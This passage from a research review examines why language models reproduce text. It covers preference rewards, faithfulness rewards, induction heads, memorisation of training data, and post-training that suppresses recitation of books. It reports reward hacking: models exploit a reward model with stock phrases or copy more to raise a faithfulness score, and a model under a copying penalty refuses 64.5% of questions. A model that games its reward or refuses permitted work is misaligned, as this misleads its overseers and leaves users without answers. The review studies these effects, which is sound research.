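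The formula implies that even a 58% preference could have a large effect. It corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.32, more than six times the β of 0.05 that the researchers used. If copying had earned a fixed bonus of that size with everything else equal, a copying rate of 10% would have risen to about 99%. In fact, overlap changed by only a few points, and it fell in the larger model, so other qualities must have mattered more. The labellers also wanted the summary to cover the important points, and the best way to fit those into 48 tokens is often to rewrite them.

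When the researchers optimised a model too hard against an earlier reward model, it produced strange summaries full of stock phrases. Several summaries of unrelated posts included the words "despite tried reasonable compromise offer". The model had learned to reuse wording because this was rewarded, but the wording didn't come from the source, so this wasn't copying either.

There is a small hint that reward may contribute to self-repetition. The larger reward model preferred a post's title to the same title repeated twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller one, so it penalised obvious duplication quite weakly.

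### Rewards for staying faithful to a source

Developers now often use an automatic checker instead of a human labeller to estimate whether the source passages support each sentence of an answer. The share of supported sentences, called a faithfulness reward, can then serve as the training signal. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on this reward encourages copying in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents.

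They treat a sentence as copied if at least half its words lie inside matches of five or more words with the passages. With k for the share of sentences that are copied, and s_c and s_w for the shares of copied and newly written sentences that the checker accepts, the reward is:

R = s_w + k · (s_c − s_w)

On ASQA, a set of factual questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of the new sentences written by Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, and 4.2% of the sentences it copied. At those rates, an answer with no copied sentences would score 0.847 on average, and an entirely copied one would score 0.958. The model can therefore raise its reward by copying more, even if the sentences it writes itself become no more accurate.

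Copied text tends to contain fewer errors, so it makes sense for the checker to score it higher. In a collection of 131,087 model-written sentences with human error labels, 12.2% of the newly written sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. Even before any training, choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers increased copying for every model and question set that Pham and colleagues tried.

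They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers and makes the above-average ones more likely. The share of words inside copied runs rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, which resembles the GPT-2 result, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. Multiplying the averages suggests that the model copied fewer words per answer, roughly 10 after training compared with 29 before.

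That run had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, the copied share barely changed (39.2%), but answers became shorter and refusals rose from 6% to 15%. Subtracting points for copying cut the share to 11.8%, but the model refused to answer 64.5% of the questions. DPO raised the copied share to 53.4%. When the researchers used only pairs in which both answers contained nearly the same amount of copied text, DPO still raised it to 44.9%, so preferring the better-supported answer was enough to increase copying.

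The most direct evidence comes from changing the reward. Pham and colleagues designed a reward that credits a sentence only if the model wrote it, the passages support it and it adds something to the question. Across five question sets, the copied share for Qwen3.5-9B fell from 28.1% to 22.2%. When they removed only the rule against copied sentences, the share instead rose from 28.1% to 33.3%. They trained the version without the rule only once, but it is hard to explain a difference this large by anything other than the incentive.

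Pham and colleagues use "base model" for the model they started from, which had already had instruction training, so their experiments don't compare a pretrained model with its post-trained version. The experiments show what one further reward can do to an assistant, but they can't show how much of the original 38.8% came from earlier post-training.

There is less evidence that judges favour copying when they assess whole answers. Pham and colleagues asked two language models which answer would serve a reader better, with instructions designed to favour neither copied text nor padding. One of their training methods, which scored each sentence for support, increased copying in nearly every test, but its answers won about half of the comparisons with the starting model (49.5% and 48.0%). They also cite a 2023 study by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, who found that search engines with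 more precise citations copied more from their sources and seemed less useful to people. Rewarding support can therefore encourage copying even where a reader's overall judgement would not.

### How far this applies to long articles

Experiments with 75-token summaries can show that preference training can cause source copying, but not how much of the copying in a 2,000-word article it causes. Pham and colleagues' newer experiments don't show this either, because their "long-form" answers averaged only about 50 to 110 words before training. None of these experiments measured overlap with the training data, which preference training may affect differently.

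The task changes with length. Two well-chosen sentences from a news story can make a good summary, but an article about a city's buses needs its own order, and sentences from different parts of a thirty-page report may not fit together. Labellers can also spot a copied sentence quickly in a 500-token post, but few would search thirty pages for it, so copying would be a less convenient shortcut.

The incentive to copy each sentence could also be weaker in longer answers. Under a faithfulness reward, replacing a written sentence with a copied one raises the score of an n-sentence answer by (s_c − s_w)/n. At the ASQA rates above, that is about 0.022 in a five-sentence answer and 0.001 in a hundred-sentence article. But a longer article also has more room for mistakes. At the human-labelled error rates, about twelve of a hundred newly written sentences would contain errors, compared with about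 two of a hundred copied ones. A labeller who counts errors instead of calculating the share of correct sentences might have a stronger reason to prefer the copied article.

Reward models may also treat long articles differently from short answers. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long texts, found that models with high overall scores did significantly worse on long-form writing, and that they responded to length in different ways. It didn't test copying, so it is still unknown whether reward models favour copied passages in a 2,000-word article.

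## The case that copying comes from pretraining or the architecture

Before Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on labellers' preferences, the model already opened its news summaries with the article's first words about twice as often as human writers did. The training then made this copying much more common.

On the pretraining view, next-token prediction should teach a model to reuse text verbatim. Phrases recur within a document, as when a news story names the same minister six times or a contract repeats its defined terms. Passages also recur across documents, because websites reprint the same licences, press releases and quotations. A model that uses both kinds of repetition predicts the next token better, so it can learn to copy from its context and from memory before any post-training.

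### Copying from the context

Most language models are transformers, layered networks in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

Suppose the report on the city's buses contains "Ridership fell by a third in the winter of 2019", and the model has just written "Ridership fell by". The copying then works like this:

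1. In an early layer, one head passes information about each token to the position after it. The position of "a" in the report now also carries the information that "by" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "by", with this information at every earlier position, and finds a match at "a".
3. The head passes "a" forward, which makes "a" more probable as the next token.
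4. Once the model has written "a", the same steps make "third" more probable, and so on through the sentence.

A thirty-page report contains "by" hundreds of times, so a match on one token is a poor guide to what comes next. Olsson and colleagues' definition allows for matches on several recent tokens. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to copy random strings of letters and estimated how many recent letters it uses to find its place. They tested it on strings in which a run of letters appeared twice, usually followed by a different letter each time. Accuracy held up when the run was four letters or shorter and began to fall at five, so the model seems to use roughly the last five letters.

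This mechanism works regardless of which words are involved, so a model can copy an unpublished report that it never saw in training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that ordinary attention heads learn the mechanism during standard training, so nobody has to design induction heads into the network.

Models also learn to copy early in pretraining. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training, and in those with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is perhaps 1–2% of pretraining for a large model. The researchers compared predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after this window. The models became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared. But the tendency to repeat also made them worse at predicting the first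 "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all the benefit of more context disappeared. Their evidence for large models is mostly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes the mechanism in larger networks as more complex, though still based on matching repeated sequences.

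These experiments measure how well a model predicts text that someone else has written. They show that pretraining gives a model the means to copy, but an induction head only makes the copied word more likely, and other parts of the network can outweigh it. The experiments don't measure how often that happens when a model writes a 2,000-word article. Induction heads also work on the model's own earlier sentences, so they may contribute to repetition loops.

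### Copying from memory

Collections of web text contain a lot of duplication. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word sentence about wedding design that occurred 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. About 7% of C4's tokens belonged to runs of at least 50 tokens that also occurred elsewhere in the collection. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, the figure was 19%. Training on each extra copy can further increase the probability that the model assigns to the same words.

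The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on each of three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents and one without long repeated passages. When the model trained on the original wrote without a prompt, over 1% of its tokens were part of a memorised passage. Deduplication cut this about tenfold. The architecture was the same each time, so the data must have caused the difference.

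Other studies have also found that repetition matters. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, cite a 2022 study by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues in which reproduction rose more than proportionally with the number of copies, and models seldom memorised text that was rarely duplicated. Xiong and colleagues also report that larger models memorise more, and that a model is more likely to continue a passage word for word if the prompt already contains a long stretch of it. That could matter in a long article, because the more of a memorised passage a model has reproduced, the stronger the cue to continue it.

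Deduplication doesn't always help this much. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two sets of Pythia models, one trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and the other on a deduplicated version of it. The largest standard model, Pythia-12B, had memorised 1.62% of its training sequences. The deduplicated models memorised only slightly less than their counterparts, possibly because they went through their smaller dataset one and a half times. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) re-examined the three C4 models and found that deduplication helped with passages repeated up to about 100 times, but not with those repeated more often. It suggests this is because any practical filter misses some near-copies.

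The studies also measured different things. A model that can complete a passage from its opening may never write it unprompted. Lee and colleagues' 1% is closer to a measure of copying in ordinary writing, although it too comes from text the model wrote without any request.

### What base models reproduce when they write

The most direct evidence comes from two studies of how many n-grams in a base model's output are new, though both are now mainly of historical interest. In the first, McCoy and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-2 reproduced passages of over 1,000 words. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, made the same kind of measurement with Pythia, whose training data they could search in full.

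Pythia-12B wrote 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each, with no prompt and no adjustment to its probabilities. For comparison, the researchers used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete. For each token, they recorded the length of the longest run of tokens ending there that appears in the Pile.

| Measure | Pythia-12B | Later human text |
|---|---|---|
| Two-token runs not in the Pile | 8% | 5% |
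| Ten-token runs not in the Pile | 93% | 98% |
| 100-token runs not in the Pile | 99% | 100% |
| Average match length | 6.19 tokens | 4.74 tokens |
| Longest match | 376 tokens | 66 tokens |

Pythia-12B combined neighbouring tokens in slightly more unusual ways than people did, but it reproduced more long runs. Many of the copied runs were licences and standard code. One 64-token run, from a software licence notice, occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. The figures for long matches are therefore weak evidence about articles and essays.

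The average match length also varied with model size. It was 4.18 tokens for the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, and the three smallest models all scored below the human text. Pretraining on the Pile therefore wasn't enough by itself to push a model's copying above the human level on this measure.

McCoy and colleagues found the reverse pattern in earlier, smaller models. Merrill and colleagues report that only 2–3% of those models' two-token runs were new, compared with 6% in human text, while their longer runs were more novel than people's. They suggest that the scale of the models and data may explain the difference. The choice of human text may also have contributed, because McCoy and colleagues used validation text, which comes from the same collection as the training data but is held back from training. When Merrill and colleagues used the Pile's validation text,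 a quarter of the documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, and the average match was 29.94 tokens. Compared with that text, Pythia's output looks more novel at every length.

A perfect next-token predictor, sampled without adjustment, would reproduce its training data about as often as a new document from the same collection does. Pythia reproduced less than that, although more than later human text did. Pretraining can thus account for a good deal of corpus overlap, because web documents overlap with one another. If a model copies more than comparable documents in its training data do, there must be another cause, such as imperfect learning, a low temperature or a reward.

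The figures may not carry over to current base models. The Pile has 334 billion tokens, while the OLMo 2 index described earlier covers 4.6 trillion. Larger models should memorise more, but cleaner data should reduce memorisation, so the net effect is hard to guess. Researchers could repeat the count at that scale using the OLMo models' public data.

### Overlap in answers to ordinary requests

Chat models, which are what people mostly use, also reproduce web text when nobody is trying to make them do so. Aerni and colleagues gave models 3,696 prompts covering 15 writing tasks. On average, 7% to 15% of a model's output was in passages of at least 50 characters that matched web text. Google's Gemini 1.5 models had the lowest rates, and Claude 3 Opus had the highest. Rates were similar in real users' conversations with older models.

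People doing similar tasks overlapped less than the models did. Their median overlap was zero for stories, explanations and film reviews, while the models' medians were as high as 7.5%. The human stories and explanations were about 500 words long, which makes this one of the more relevant comparisons for long-form writing.

Overlap varied greatly with the type of writing. Encyclopedia entries averaged over 27% overlap, while half the stories written for prompts from a Reddit fiction forum had no 50-character match. Every model's average was at least three times as high for explanatory writing as for creative writing.

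In one part of the experiment, Aerni and colleagues asked models for news articles about real events from before and after each model's training cutoff. Overlap with web text was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which is fairly direct evidence of memorization. Articles about the later events still overlapped with the web, presumably because many stock phrases and background details recur across news stories.

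All the writing in this study came from chat or instruct models. The only base model, Pythia-70M, was used only to measure how predictable the matched strings were. The results therefore can't show whether the overlap existed before post-training.

Much of the copying is not fixed by the weights. When Aerni and colleagues added an instruction to use only wording that nobody could find online, average overlap for the Llama 3.1 models fell from around 16% to around 6%. If one instruction can do that, post-training could plausibly change the default as well. Even with the instruction, models occasionally reproduced passages of 600–700 characters, which look more like memorization than a habit of style.

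### Separating the data from the architecture

A base model and its post-trained version normally share both their architecture and their pretraining data, so if they copy equally, either could be responsible. Induction heads depend on both, because an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form them and must be trained on text in which sequences recur. Separating the two causes requires comparing models that differ in only one of them. The deduplication experiments change the data but keep the architecture. Jelassi and colleagues changed the architecture, comparing Pythia with Mamba models trained on the same data with the same tokeniser.

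Mamba is a state-space model. It reads one token at a time and compresses everything so far into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps information about every earlier token. This puts a hard limit on copying. If the state can take |S| different values, the model can give at most |S| different answers after reading its input. There are Dᴸ possible strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, so for a random string:

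probability of a perfect copy ≤ |S| / Dᴸ

To reliably copy L random tokens from a vocabulary of size D, the state therefore needs about L · log₂ D bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token takes 15.6 bits, so a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold about 2,050 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy much longer strings if they contain few repeated runs, which can make the lookup match the wrong position.

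In practice the gap appeared well before a Mamba model ran out of room to store the text. The researchers gave each model two copies of a passage from C4, followed by the passage's first word, to see whether it would produce a third copy. The smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, did far better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text from the Pile. When they shuffled the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, even the largest Mamba model failed on every 300-token string.

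Jelassi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to copy, and the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best alternative. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) later changed only the starting weights of a small Mamba model. Within a few hundred steps, the model learned to copy strings twice as long as those it trained on with reasonable accuracy, whereas earlier work had taken tens of thousands of steps. Some of the difference between the models was therefore in how easily they learn to copy, not in what their design allows.

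Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, tested larger pretrained models, including a Mamba-2 base model with 8 billion parameters. They named a person before showing the model a phone book, so it only had to retain one number. It still did badly with long phone books, though putting a marker word before the right entry more than doubled its accuracy on them. When they artificially strengthened the gates that control how much of each token enters the state, only for the digits of the right number, accuracy was almost perfect. The state therefore had enough room, but information about which entry mattered reached the gates too late, after the layers where it was needed.

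The architecture clearly affects how well a model copies from its prompt, partly by making some things easier to learn in training. But these tests asked for an exact copy or a specific fact, so they don't show whether a transformer is more inclined than a Mamba model to copy when asked for an original article. Jelassi and colleagues also explicitly left out copying from training data. A more informative test would be to have Pythia and Mamba write articles from the same report, then count the copied passages.

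### What the view predicts

If copying comes from pretraining or the architecture, a base model and its post-trained version should reuse text at roughly the same rate when they do the same task under the same conditions. The task has to match closely because Aerni and colleagues found that overlap differs between types of writing. A base model that drifts from an encyclopedia entry into a story would show much less overlap, whatever the effect of post-training.

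If this view is right, matches should also favour passages that occur many times in the pretraining data, become more common in larger models and decrease when developers remove duplicates. They should already appear in checkpoints from before post-training. Most matches in the post-trained model's output should come from the pretraining data, and few from the fine-tuning examples. Research on code generation offers some indirect support. Xiong and colleagues report that text memorised during fine-tuning often survived reinforcement learning, while models memorised little of the reinforcement learning data. They also note that research on this question is limited.

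A rise in copying after preference training, with the prompt and sampling unchanged, would count against the view that copying comes from pretraining or the architecture. Ziegler and colleagues found such a rise in source copying in short summaries. Copying in Pham and colleagues' experiments rose or fell depending on the reward, which is also hard to reconcile with this view. Pretraining and architecture therefore can't fully explain source copying, though they could still explain most corpus overlap.

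A large fall after post-training would contradict the prediction of equal reuse too, even if memorised books, for example, were still in the weights.

If a base model and its post-trained version copied the same amount overall, that would be weaker evidence than it seems that copying comes from pretraining or the architecture, because one stage of post-training can increase copying while another reduces it. The effects of the two stages partly cancelled out in Stiennon and colleagues' smaller model.

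## The case that post-training hides memorised text

Three studies that tested whether models can recite well-known books all found less verbatim reuse after post-training. Neither of the explanations so far predicts a large fall, since one predicts a rise and the other no change. The explanation proposed for the fall is that the books are still in the weights and post-training has only made the model much less likely to produce them.

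### Reciting novels and retelling them

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *COPYBENCH*, tested models that are now old on popular novels still under copyright. They gave each model 200 words from a novel, asked it to continue, and compared the result with the novel's next 50 words. A continuation counted as literal copying if it scored above 0.8 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Passing that threshold takes roughly 40 matching words out of 50. Base and post-trained models both received an instruction and worked examples, so their prompts were more alike than in many such comparisons.

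In a separate test, the models had to write an original story from an opening based on an event in a novel. A program checked the story for about 20 major events from the novel's plot. Chen and colleagues report how often a story contained more than five of these events and how often it named more than three of the novel's characters who weren't in the prompt. They also asked the models factual questions about the books and scored the answers from 0 to 100.

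| Model | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 2.4% | 4.0% | 10.3% | 30.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, Tulu | 1.0% | 2.8% | 4.6% | 28.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, Tulu with DPO | 0.4% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 28.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, Chat | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 21.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 1.0% | 1.3% | 6.9% | 23.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Instruct | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 21.3 |
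| Llama 3 70B, base | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, Instruct | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |

Recitation of the novel fell most in Llama 3 70B, from about 239 of 2,274 tests with the base model to about 5 with the instruct version.

The Llama 2 rows give some idea of which part of post-training is responsible. Meta made the Chat model with private data, while the Tulu models come from public instruction and preference data. The Tulu model with DPO copied less than the base model, but it still reproduced events and characters about three times as often as Chat did. Preference training in general may therefore not fully explain Chat's lower rate, and Meta's data may have included something specific, such as examples that discouraged recitation. This evidence is only suggestive, because DPO did lower literal copying in the Tulu model from 1.0% to 0.4%, and Chen and colleagues say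 the mechanism is unclear.

After instruction tuning, Mixtral's literal copying almost disappeared, but its event copying, or reuse of plot events, rose from 1.3% to 2.0%. That rise is only about 12 more stories out of 1,770, and human annotators disagreed with about a third of the program's event matches, so it could easily be noise. A smaller Tulu model shows a clearer increase, from 0.3% in the base Llama 2 13B to 0.6% after Tulu's instruction tuning and 1.5% after DPO. Event copying is not verbatim reuse, so a study that counted only exact matches would have missed these increases.

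The falls in literal copying don't prove that the models still store the novels. The fact-recall scores suggest that they do, since Llama 3 70B lost 98% of its literal copying but only about a quarter of its fact-recall score. However, a model can know how a novel ends without storing its sentences.

Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments shows that a model can copy less without forgetting anything. They used a decoding method called MemFree, which rejects any token that would complete an n-gram from the protected books. Literal copying by the Llama 3 70B base model fell from 10.5% to 0.6%, although its weights were the same. Its fact recall didn't change, and its event copying rose from 6.9% to 7.2%.

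### Text that came back after more training

A better test of whether the text is still in the model is whether it can be recovered without showing it to the model again. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Memorization* with the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 70B. They took nine books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly old works, and divided them into overlapping passages. For each passage, they gave the model 500 tokens and compared the next 30 it generated with the book.

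Their main measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. The base model's median score was above 0.4 for five books and below 0.2 for the other four. Its median for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* was 1, so it produced exactly the right set of tokens for at least half of the passages. The instruct model's scores were close to noise for all nine books. *Alice* is out of copyright, so whatever kept the instruct model from reciting wasn't limited to copyrighted books.

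Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned the instruct model on passages from other books. Its scores rose for the same five books that the base model had memorised, reaching about 0.9 for *Alice*, but not for the other four. Two of those are obscure, and the other two were added to Project Gutenberg only after the model's training data ended.

The extra training didn't include any of the nine books, so it couldn't have taught the model their wording. It also did little to improve the base model's recall, which suggests that it removed an obstacle rather than improving recall in general. In a larger test with 32 books, more popular books tended to score higher (correlation 0.5), as expected if the text came from pretraining data that contained many copies of them.

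The recovery was only partial, as most of the instruct model's scores stayed below the base model's. Post-training may have erased some of the text, or the extra training may not have fully removed the obstacle. Only about 0.15% of the weights changed by more than their original size, mainly in the early layers. Brief fine-tuning tends to make small changes anyway, so this doesn't show where in the network the obstacle was.

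The original comparison has a problem, however, because the base model received the book as plain text, while the instruct model received it inside a chat template. An assistant that finds a page of a novel in a user's message may comment on the page instead of continuing it. It would then score close to zero even if nothing in its training had discouraged recitation. Further fine-tuning could also fix this by teaching the model to continue the text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the books stayed in the weights, but weaker evidence about why the assistant didn't produce them.

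### The 405-billion-parameter model

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, compared the base and instruct versions of the largest Llama 3.1 model. They measured how much of a book a model could reproduce over many attempts:

bmc@k = (words of the book inside at least one match of k or more words) / (words in the book)

The name stands for "book memorization coverage". In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, each prompt summarised a 300-to-500-word excerpt from the book and asked for a passage of the same length in the author's style. The model wrote 100 passages for each prompt. A program compared all of them with the whole book, removed wording that also appeared in the prompt, and marked every word of the book that was still inside a match. Liu and colleagues set k to 5 and report the percentage of the book's words that were marked, whereas the overlap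 measures described earlier are shares of the model's output.

The base model scored as high as 92.0, while the instruct model scored between 10.5 and 24.5. Further fine-tuning raised the instruct model's scores to between 49.7 and 80.3.

The instruct model's lowest scores are about what chance would produce. Liu and colleagues found an average score of 0.90 between two unrelated books, and 11.10 between a book and passages that models had written for a different book. The 11.10 average comes from other models, so it is only a rough guide for Llama. The instruct model's highest score, 24.5, is about three standard deviations above that average and may partly reflect memorised text.

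The base model's results also included an unbroken stretch of up to 2,680 matched words. If its prompts asked for only 300 to 500 words at a time, this stretch must have come from several outputs. Even so, chance matches that cover about a tenth of a book wouldn't fill 2,680 words in a row.

### A dispute over short matches

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argued that Liu and colleagues' coverage measure is invalid. Cooper, who has worked on several studies of memorised books, objected mainly to the headline claim that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of some books.

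One objection is that a five-word match is too short to show memorisation. Studies that extract training data usually count only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Any competent writer could produce a run such as "two cups on the table" without copying it from a particular novel. The models also write 100 passages for every part of a book, or about 100 times as much text as the book contains, which gives them many chances to produce such phrases by chance. A phrase that matches once also counts everywhere it occurs in the book.

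The summaries in the prompts make this worse. Suppose a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a night-time walk to the marsh. A model that has never seen the book could still write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". If the book contains that sentence, all eight words count as memorised, because the program removes only runs of five or more words that also appear in the prompt. The comparison with unrelated books doesn't rule out such matches, since those prompts described a different story. Cooper would have preferred Liu and colleagues to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training data ended.

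Liu and colleagues' results partly support these objections. In one of their controls, GPT-4o's score on *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3 to 19.4, while the longest passage it reproduced in a single output stayed at 18 words. Cooper also counted 24 results out of 243 with coverage between 20% and 51%, although no single output contained a match longer than 20 words with the passage it was meant to reproduce.

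At least one version of the paper breaks coverage down by match length, although Cooper complains that the paper doesn't. In the larger of its two sets of results, 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. In the other set, the figures were 89.8% and 1.7%. Some books were very different. For example, matches of 50 or more words covered 68.9% of *Coraline* in GPT-4o's results.

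Cooper accepts that the long matches are genuine and that further fine-tuning can reveal text a model memorised earlier. Cooper even finds it "very plausible" that fine-tuning could expose huge amounts of memorised copyrighted text in leading models. But Cooper disputes how much of each book these results show, and the legal claims that Liu and colleagues base on them. A reader couldn't use the scattered fragments in place of the book, and Cooper estimates that generating them cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone.

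Cooper doesn't discuss the Llama comparison, but the same objections apply to part of it. False matches can't explain why the instruct model scored so much lower than the base model, because an assistant that follows a summary closely should, if anything, pick up more words from it and score higher. But short matches could account for part of the recovery after further fine-tuning, so the score of 80.3 is better evidence that some memorised text came back than of how much did.

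### Stored text and emitted text

The dispute depends on the distinction between what Cooper calls memorisation, where a model's weights hold a piece of training text in some form, and extraction, where the model's outputs reproduce that text. This distinction matters for any comparison between base and post-trained models because a long enough match shows that the model stores the text, but the model may still store it when no match is found.

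A small drop in the probability of each token can hide a memorised passage. If a base model has begun such a passage and gives each of the next 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.99, it will complete the passage about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). If post-training lowers each probability to 0.9, the correct token is still by far the most likely one at every step, but the model will complete the passage only about 0.5% of the time. A user who asks once will almost certainly not see it, while a researcher who asks 100 times has about a 40% chance of seeing it at least once.

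A score pooled over 100 attempts doesn't measure how much copied text a typical output contains. It is closer to a measure of what the model can be made to produce. For a study of ordinary writing, the amount in a single draft is usually more relevant.

With a commercial service, a fall in copying may come from a filter rather than the model. Liu and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty response with a code for recitation and the title of the book. A count of copied words would record no copying in that response. Researchers can avoid this problem by running open-weight models such as Llama without a filter.

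Lower reuse after post-training is therefore evidence of a change in what the model emits. By itself, it doesn't show what the model can still recall, which takes separate evidence such as Ma and colleagues' recovery test. It also doesn't count against pretraining as the source of the copied text. The model could reproduce *Alice* again after training on other books because it had learned *Alice* before post-training.

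Such a fall is also compatible with post-training teaching a model to copy. Post-training could discourage the model from reciting novels while rewarding it for repeating sentences from a report in the prompt. Hiding memorised text wouldn't stop this copying, because the model can still read the report.

### Known books and ordinary articles

The recitation tests prompt models with a long passage from the original, such as 200 words of a novel, because it is a strong cue. Ordinary requests for an article don't include such a passage. Without one, a base model would recite much less, and the gap between it and its post-trained version could shrink or reverse. The outputs were also short, at 50 words in Chen and colleagues' test and 30 tokens in most of Ma and colleagues' tests. The main exception is an experiment in which Ma and colleagues repeatedly fed the output of the earlier Llama 3 70B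 base model back into its prompt. Starting from 500 tokens of *Alice*, the model produced a close copy of the whole book.

Liu and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, before they fine-tuned it, is the closest to an ordinary writing task. The model wrote passages of a few hundred words from plot summaries of 81 books, without being given any of the original text. Its average coverage was 7.36%, even after pooling 100 attempts per passage, and its longest match was 26 words. The passages followed the plot in the model's own wording. This suggests that an assistant asked for fiction seldom recites a novel, even when the prompt describes one closely. But OpenAI hasn't released the base version of GPT-4o, so there is no way to tell whether post-training is the reason.

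Ordinary articles also contain a different kind of borrowed text, which post-training evidently hasn't removed. Aerni and colleagues found plenty of text that matched web pages in assistants' answers to everyday requests, much of it in encyclopedia-style writing. The two kinds of reuse also seem to respond differently to instructions. Asking for original wording greatly reduced the overlap in Aerni and colleagues' tests, but when Chen and colleagues told models not to copy existing books, literal copying barely changed. Chen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning doesn't teach a model to detect when its output comes from a protected text. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the contrast may have other causes.

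Recitation tests are more relevant to an article that quotes a famous work. Once a draft on *Alice* includes the book's opening paragraph, the model's context contains a memorised passage, much as in Ma and colleagues' test. A base model might then continue the book's text for pages, while an assistant might stop after the quotation and return to the argument.

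## Whether preference training raises overlap with existing text

Post-training made models recite famous books much less often, but most writing tasks don't involve a famous book. In ordinary prose, overlap with existing text consists mainly of short phrases, and two studies got conflicting results on how post-training affects it. Lu and colleagues found that models overlapped more with web text after post-training, while Padmakumar and colleagues found that OLMo-7B overlapped less with its own training data. Both studies may have tested the same two OLMo models, since they cite the same 2024 paper for them and Lu and colleagues used the largest model in each open family.

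### More overlap after alignment

Lu and colleagues gave each model an opening sentence from a novel and asked it to continue for a few paragraphs. They sampled with a top-p of 0.9 and stopped each text at 288 tokens, or a little over 200 words. Their reference corpus was RedPajama, a large public collection of web pages. They compared OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's LLaMA 2 and OLMo.

The Creativity Index falls as more of a text's words lie inside matches with existing text. After alignment, it was on average 30.1% lower when only verbatim matches counted (p = 1.3 × 10⁻¹²), but only 8.9% lower when close paraphrases also counted (p = 0.01). Much of the wording that had counted as original in the base models' texts was therefore a close paraphrase of something on the web. Lu and colleagues suspect that the aligned models had learned styles that people prefer, which made their wording more uniform.

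These percentages mostly describe short phrases. In most of the texts, hardly any words were part of a match of 12 or more words, so the fall must come mainly from matches of 5 to 11 words. The fall is therefore compatible with the recitation tests, because a model can stop reciting novels and still use more stock phrases than before.

The base models' prompts are a weak point. The paper's appendix gives one prompt for novels, "Please write a few paragraphs for a novel starting with the following prompt", and no separate version for base models. A base model might have continued this with more writing prompts instead of a story. A list of standard prompts would increase its overlap with the web, while rambling or incoherent text would probably reduce it. Lu and colleagues don't report how many of the base models' outputs were stories.

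Some of the gap between the GPT models could also come from differences in pretraining. The appendix lists davinci-002 as the base model for both text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI released davinci-002 after both, in 2023, to replace the original GPT-3 base models. OpenAI's *Model index for researchers* traced text-davinci-003 back to a different base model, code-davinci-002. The LLaMA 2 and OLMo pairs don't have this problem, but the 30.1% average includes the GPT models.

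Lu and colleagues attribute the fall to reinforcement learning from human feedback. However, their comparison covers everything between the base model and the finished assistant, including supervised fine-tuning. OLMo's instruct model had supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, so its preference training didn't use reinforcement learning.

### Less overlap in OLMo-7B

Padmakumar and colleagues gave OLMo-7B and its instruct version 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a children's story from its opening, writing one line of poetry from an instruction, and solving a practical problem with household objects. Each model wrote one answer per prompt at a temperature of 1.0. The base model also received five randomly chosen worked examples of the task.

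The researchers searched for each answer's n-grams in OLMo's pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO data. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the answers' quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The reference texts are the answers that came with each dataset.

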